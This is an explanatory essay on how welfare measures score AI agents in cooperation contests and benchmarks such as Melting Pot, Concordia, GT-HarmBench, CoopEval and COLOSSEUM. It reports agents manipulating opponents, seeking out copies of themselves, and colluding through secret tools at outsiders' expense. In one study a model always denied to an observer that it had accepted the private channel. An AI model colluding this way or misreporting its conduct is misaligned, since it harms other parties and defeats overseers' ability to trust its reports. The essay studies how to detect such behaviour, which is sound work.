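Both players gain from either deal, so both deals satisfy the contest's condition, but the buyer's return nearly doubles in the second. A count of cooperators would be two in either case, while the product of the profits, which is Nash welfare with no deal as the fallback, falls from 2.25 to 0.29. In a well-built scenario, players can't profit without a deal, but their interests still conflict over how to share the profit.

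The strike scenario shows how much depends on the designers' idea of cooperation. Workers cooperate by striking and win higher wages, but the boss who pays those wages is also a character in the scenario and is worse off. Many people would call this fair, but the designers are judging whose welfare matters when they label striking as cooperative. Without the label, a strike looks much like a cartel, whose members also gain by acting together at an outsider's expense.

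Labels can also be wrong for a particular group of partners. When four Melting Pot bots already keep the river clean, the visitors that benefit the group most are those that eat, and a designer who labelled cleaning as cooperative and eating as selfish would penalise them.

Some of the skills that scored well were dual-use. Smith and colleagues estimated abilities with the same kind of model as the 2025 study, but with tags that the designers had fixed before the contest. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the top agents from the organisers' baseline agent. An agent can persuade others to join an alliance or to accept a bad price. One team described an agent that manipulated its opponents' reasoning by repeating their stated actions in altered form. If that worked, it would raise a score based on the agent's own return, just as honest persuasion would.

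Some agents still tried to identify particular co-players. Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself so that it could cooperate with them. Sherlock looked for likely colluders and changed strategy depending on whether it found any. They finished 20th and 23rd of the 26 agents in the main ranking, so there is no sign that the approach helped. But the incentive to treat insiders and outsiders differently remained, because the new scenarios had not changed whose returns counted.

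### Scores from a small model of 2024

The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0, the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario, to 1, the highest. Averages varied widely between scenarios and came close to 0.9 in one. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following or discouraging anti-social behaviour.

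The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* reports that 15 entries did better than the strongest baseline. That matches the main ranking, but only five were clearly better in a statistical comparison that accounted for differences between scenarios.

These scores don't show how today's much stronger models would perform. Gemma 2 sometimes lost track of the task or announced one action and took another, so a low score could result from such errors rather than an uncooperative strategy. Several participants also said that their agents had scored much higher during development, which suggests that they had tuned the agents too closely to the public scenarios.

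### Rankings and cross-play

The organisers ranked the agents with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. An agent's rating rises when it beats another agent and falls when it loses. The leader was rated 1588 and the agent in fourth place 1564. On the usual Elo scale, this difference means the leader should win only 53% of comparisons between the two.

Smith and colleagues checked the ranking with three voting-based methods for evaluating agents. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head. Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head results in order, from the clearest to the least clear, and skips any that would create a cycle. Iterative maximal lotteries repeatedly applies the probabilistic method that Lanctot and colleagues favour. The leading agents then played one another in a final, and the organisers ranked them again. The table gives each agent's place.

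| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Final, Elo | Final, all three voting methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 | 4 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 | 5 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| loss aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 15 (tied) | 14 (tied) | 14 | 5 | 6 |

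The report mentions both five and six finalists. Five were entries, and the sixth was the baseline. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists three winners and two honourable mentions, which also makes five.

Smith and colleagues write that the same top three emerged under every method, but their results don't support this. Super_agent was third by Elo but sixth under Copeland's method. The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, ranged from second to eighth under the methods in the table. Changing the voting rule mattered less at the top, where MegaMind came first or tied for first each time.

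Changing the partners mattered more. MegaMind came last by Elo in the final, behind even the baseline, and fourth of six under the voting methods. The winning agent was built to look for common ground while still pursuing its own profit, whereas MegaMind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. The organisers didn't test what caused the change, and five entries in one final are too few to establish that it rewarded the more cooperative design.

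Organisers who design scenarios can't foresee every partner an agent might meet. Cross-play helps because other entrants supply strategies that the organisers wouldn't have written. An agent that has learned to exploit one kind of bot may not meet that kind among the finalists. In the 2023 contest, agents could identify the bots as outsiders because the bots couldn't answer a greeting. Agents from rival teams would also fail to answer it, but some might fight back more effectively than the bots did.

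Cross-play adds variety but doesn't measure harm by itself. It can even encourage harm if the ranking compares players in the same game. Suppose two finalists have 10 points each, and one can either propose a deal that gives both 12 or attack, leaving itself with 11 and its rival with 5. A ranking based on wins favours the attack, because the deal would produce only a draw, although the attacker ends up with fewer points than the deal would have given it.

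Organisers could avoid this by giving each finalist the average return of everyone in its games. The deal would then score 12 and the attack 8. But that average is utilitarian welfare divided by the number of players, so this version of cross-play would put a welfare measure back into the ranking.

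## Tests of welfare measures on language-model agents

Results from several 2026 studies can show how often welfare measures disagree outside invented examples. The agents in these studies are language models, whereas those in the Melting Pot Contest were trained or hand-written policies. The same measures apply to both because they are calculated only from the players' payoffs.

### Agreement in two-player games

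The best evidence that one measure may be enough comes from *GT-HarmBench*. It used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a public database of AI risks into 1,535 short stories in which two parties each choose between two actions. Each story follows one of six standard games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs between −10 and 10. Fifteen models made the choices, and in the main results the same model decided for both parties. The same outcome is best by sum, minimum and product in 90% of the stories, and all the exceptions are games of Chicken.

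Much of this agreement follows from how the games are defined. In four of the six, at least one outcome where the players' choices match is better for both players than any outcome where they don't, so every measure that rises with each player's payoff is highest at a match. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator gets the lowest payoff in the game, so that outcome has the lowest minimum payoff. The product of its payoffs is 0, because the benchmark first subtracts each player's lowest possible payoff. The sum could be highest when only one player cooperates if the defector gained enough, but in all 490 prisoner's dilemma stories two cooperators get more in total than a cooperator and a defector.

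In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The payoffs below are invented. The product column adds 5 to each payoff, since the lowest is −5.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | 6 | 3 | 8 × 8 = 64 |
| One drives on | (5, 1) | 6 | 1 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Both drive on | (−5, −5) | −10 | −5 | 0 × 0 = 0 |

The sum ties the first two outcomes, while the minimum and the product favour both swerving. Now suppose that driving on alone pays 6 instead of 5. The sum favours (6, 1) by 7 to 6, and the minimum still favours (3, 3). The product depends on how bad the crash is. If a crash costs each driver c points, the products are

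(3 + c)² = 9 + 6c + c² for (3, 3), and (6 + c)(1 + c) = 6 + 7c + c² for (6, 1)

so (3, 3) wins only if c is below 3. A crash that never happened can therefore decide which of the other two outcomes ranks higher.

Mutual swerving has the highest sum of payoffs in 61% of the benchmark's 379 Chicken stories, ties for the highest in 33% and has a lower sum than another outcome in 6%. The designers checked how much the exact payoffs matter by redrawing them 1,000 times while keeping each player's order of preference. The outcome with the highest sum changed in 67% of the draws for Chicken and never in the other games, but no model moved more than two places in the overall ranking. The sum therefore appears to be enough for comparing models on this benchmark.

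Agreement can break down between two players if their roles differ. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, including a trust game in which an investor chooses whether to invest and a partner chooses whether to share the proceeds. The investor's payoff comes first.

| | Partner shares | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
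| **Investor does not invest** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

The sum is 20 if the investor invests and 8 if not, whatever the partner does. When the partner keeps everything instead of sharing, the minimum falls from 10 to 0 and the product falls from 100 to 0. Tewolde and colleagues rescale payoffs so that 0 is what a player gets if everyone defects and 1 is what it gets if everyone cooperates. On that scale, a cheated investor gets −0.67 and the partner gets 2.67, so their average is 1, the same as if the partner had shared.

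### Who has a payoff, and whose payoff counts

In the contest, focal agents harmed players whose points didn't count. *GT-HarmBench* can't reproduce this problem because it has no background players. It tests both parties and counts both payoffs in the score.

Its stories do mention outsiders, though. In one, two psychiatrists run the same drug trial at different hospitals, and each decides whether to explain the risks in full or hurry patients into signing. Only the psychiatrists have payoffs, even though the patients could suffer lasting cognitive damage. In this story, cooperation between the psychiatrists also protects the patients, but two players can also cooperate in ways that harm outsiders.

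The designers acknowledge that their games don't capture coalitions. For risks that involve more parties, they suggest treating a two-player game as a slice of the larger one, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. In the invented land game, such a slice would contain only A and B, who get 30 each if they leave C alone and 45 each if they seize C's plot without damaging it. All three measures favour the seizure, because it raises the sum of their payoffs from 60 to 90, the minimum from 30 to 45 and the product from 900 to 2,025.

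In *CoopEval*, every player is one of the tested models and receives a payoff. But a model's score is its own average payoff over all the match-ups, which is focal return, much as in the 2024 Concordia Contest. The main results also give an average over all six models, which reflects the group's welfare. They have no column for what a model's partners earned, but a reader could work this out from the paper's plots of the payoffs in each match-up.

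This affects how the models rank. When the models played each dilemma once with no further help, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o came last with −0.13, which is worse than if everyone had defected, and GPT-5.2 came first with 0.14. The ranking shows which models protected their own payoffs, and is close to the reverse of a ranking by cooperation.

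Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile, such as repeated play, a mediator, or contracts that transfer points between players. With contracts, the average score over all models rose from 0.07 to 0.80. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. No outcome in these games has a higher total than universal cooperation, and contracts don't add points. A model can therefore average more than 1 only if other players get less than 1, which its own score doesn't show.

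When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-scoring models spread, the gap between private success and group welfare narrowed. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average reached at least 0.99. At that level, another measure could detect little more in the three symmetric games. In the trust game, however, the average could be 1 even if partners cheated every investor.

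### Collusion in a text version of Clean Up

Testing what happens to outsiders requires more than two players. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) adapted Clean Up, the river-and-orchard game, for four language models. Each run had 20 games of 30 steps. An apple was worth 1 point, and an agent could freeze a neighbour for five steps.

Partway through a run, an agent could accept a secret tool and choose a partner to share it with. The tool worked only if the partner also accepted. It was either a private message channel, offered at game 5, or private strategic advice, offered at game 10. The offer included a statement that the tool was unfair to the other players. Zeng and Rudzicz ran each condition with three random seeds and compared it with runs that had no tools.

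The table treats the two colluders as focal players and the other two as background players. Every figure is an average per game, from either before or after the tool became available. The sums follow from the pair averages.

| Measure | Private messages | Private advice |
|---|---|---|
| Focal return | 6.79 → 5.87 | 6.35 → 6.61 |
| Background return | 5.54 → 0.32 | 6.19 → 0.06 |
| Sum of all four returns | 24.66 → 12.38 | 25.08 → 13.34 |
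| Minimum, at most | 5.54 → 0.32 | 6.19 → 0.06 |

Focal return fell slightly in one condition and rose slightly in the other, and neither change was statistically significant. An evaluator who looked only at focal return would have missed that the other two players lost nearly everything. In the runs without tools, the sum hardly changed at the same points, from 23.3 to 23.6 and from 23.2 to 23.8.

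The scores are averages for each pair, and the poorer member of a pair can't score above its average, so they give only an upper limit on the minimum. Equality in the runs without tools was 0.94, which helps show what a normal minimum would be. With four players, that value puts the poorest at most about a quarter below the group's average. The poorest player in those runs therefore earned at least about 4.4 points a game, compared with at most 0.32 or 0.06 under collusion.

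The sum missed the seizure without waste in the land game, but it also detected the harm here because this collusion wasted a great deal. With private advice, the colluders earned about 1 point more per game than the same two models did in the matching games without tools (6.61 against 5.62). With private messages, they earned slightly less (5.87 against 5.96). Each of the other players lost about 6 points.

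Some of the waste may have come from neglecting the river. Before the message channel opened, the two players outside the pair spent 31% of their actions on cleaning, and the future colluders spent 3%. Afterwards the outsiders almost stopped cleaning, and the colluders cleaned hardly more than before.

A count of attacks would have been misleading, because it would have made the orchard look more peaceful after the colluders got the message channel. Attacks fell from 45% of all actions to 33%, but this was because the other pair cut attacks from 26% of their actions to 2%. The colluders' rate stayed at about 65%. They probably changed their targets, which a count can't show. A measure of how long each player stays frozen, similar to the 2017 peace measure, would be more useful.

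Equality also fell, but the size of the fall depended on when the tool was introduced. Zeng and Rudzicz calculated equality from each player's total over the whole run, and it ended at 0.67 with private messages and 0.79 with private advice. The fall looks smaller with advice mainly because advice was introduced later, so the totals include more of the earlier, fairer games. If the members of each pair scored alike, equality in the games after the tool was introduced would be lower with advice (0.51) than with messages (0.55).

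The measures behaved quite differently in the same study's competitive bluffing card game. With private messages, the colluders' average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80, while the others' rose from 2.99 to 3.06. The sum of all four scores therefore rose from 26.6 to 69.7. An evaluator using the sum would have recorded a large improvement, and background return would have shown no loss. Final equality was 0.60, compared with 0.74 in runs without tools.

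It is less clear that anyone was harmed in the card game. The other players scored 3.89 in the matching games without tools, which is more than 3.06, but in the runs with private messages they were already at 2.99 before the tool was introduced. Their points didn't fall, but they went from about a third of the colluders' score to a tenth. This counts as harm if the aim is to beat the other players, but not if only a player's own points matter.

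These results come from four small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and newer models might use the tools differently. Games within a run also share a history, so Zeng and Rudzicz treat their significance tests as exploratory. The losses in Clean Up are too large for this shared history to matter much.

Newer models do accept such tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 accepted the private channel in every trial where the offer was neutrally worded and didn't mention an observer. When an observer could see only the agent's report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied having accepted the channel. Evaluators can't rely on asking agents whether they colluded, so records of what the agents did and what the other players earned are more valuable.

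### Regret and the best joint outcome

A total return doesn't show how much the group could have earned. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure the shortfall in teams of language models that are supposed to work towards one goal:

group regret = F(x*) − F(x)

Regret is F(x*) − F(x), where F is the sum of all agents' rewards, x is the set of choices they made, and x* is the set of choices with the highest possible sum. If a group earns 60 points, its regret is 0 when 60 was the most it could earn and 40 when it could have earned 100. Nakamura and colleagues call a coalition collusive by an amount Δ if its choices leave the group at least Δ below the best outcome. In practice, they compare the coalition's regret with that of the same kind of team working normally, since ordinary mistakes also cause regret. They rescale regret to between 0 and 1 so that evaluators can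 compare tasks with different stakes.

Because F is a sum, group regret misses pure transfers, such as the land game's seizure without waste. Nakamura and colleagues therefore add a measure for individuals. An agent's own regret is the extra reward it could have had by changing only its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. From this they calculate

coalition advantage = average regret of the others − average regret of the coalition

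A positive value means that the coalition's members ended up closer to their own best options than the others did.

One experiment shows why the second measure is useful. Agents ran hospital departments and scheduled patients, while another agent, the provisioner, controlled a shared stock of supplies. Nakamura and colleagues instructed some coalitions to serve themselves without lowering the group's total, and others to serve themselves regardless of the total. When the coalition included the provisioner, group regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 under both instructions, as it did in teams without them, but the coalition usually had a positive advantage. Much as in the seizure without waste, the group's total looked normal while insiders tended to do better than outsiders.

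Coalition advantage can also miss harm that the victim can't avoid, because it compares each agent's result with the results of the other choices open to that agent. Suppose A and B seize C's plot whatever C does. C gets 0 from every choice, so its regret is 0. If A and B couldn't have done better by changing their choices either, the coalition advantage is also 0, even though the returns are (45, 45, 0). The measure works better when a coalition harms victims through their own decisions, for example by misleading an agent into taking a worse job than one that was still free. To detect unavoidable harm, an evaluator still needs to compare background return with what the victims would have earned alongside other players.

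Calculating regret also requires knowing the best joint outcome. Nakamura and colleagues can find it by searching every combination of choices or from the rules of the task, because their agents make only one round of decisions. Nobody could search every combination in a Melting Pot game with a thousand steps and many players. Nakamura and colleagues list longer tasks as future work. They also assume that the evaluator knows who belongs to the coalition. Members are easier to identify in a contest, where all the focal players come from one submission.

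The evidence that models collude without instructions is weaker. Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving two agents a private channel and no reason to favour each other. Coalition advantage rose for 11 of the models. If rises and falls were equally likely, 11 or more rises would occur about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models, and 15 or more rises would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

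Outcomes still had to be measured, because suspicious talk was a poor guide to who gained. A language model scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and in the uninstructed teams its score rose by a point or more for only two of the 19 models. Across the models, the scores had a weak negative correlation with coalition advantage.

### When an extra measure adds information

In a two-player game, the focal player's return and the sum of returns determine the other player's return, and therefore every other welfare measure. With more players, they determine only the background players' average return, which can hide a very low return for one of them, so an evaluator also needs the lowest return among the background players or a measure of equality among them.

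When players have different roles, as in the trust game, extra welfare measures are useful even with two players, but averaging over roles can hide what they would detect. Suppose two models take turns as investor and partner, and each always invests as investor and keeps all the proceeds as partner. Each gets 0 in one role and 20 in the other, for an average of 10, the same as if they shared the proceeds every time. The minimum of their averages is therefore 10 in both cases. To detect the cheating, an evaluator has to calculate the minimum within each game or report investors' and partners' returns separately.

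Roles also affect how much harm a coalition can do. In the hospital experiment, coalitions of ordinary departments that tried to serve themselves without lowering the group's total had a regret of 0.20 to 0.32. Coalitions that included the provisioner had a regret of 0.02 to 0.08 across both self-serving instructions. An evaluator who tested a model only as a department might conclude that it was harmless when it seemed so only because it lacked the means to do harm. Testing the model in each role would reduce that risk.

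Where a coalition is possible, the most informative step is to calculate returns separately for coalition members and other agents, as the Clean Up results show. This requires knowing who the members are. When an evaluator suspects collusion but can't identify the colluders, the minimum and equality measures are a sensible first check, because both fell sharply in Clean Up whichever tool the colluders had.
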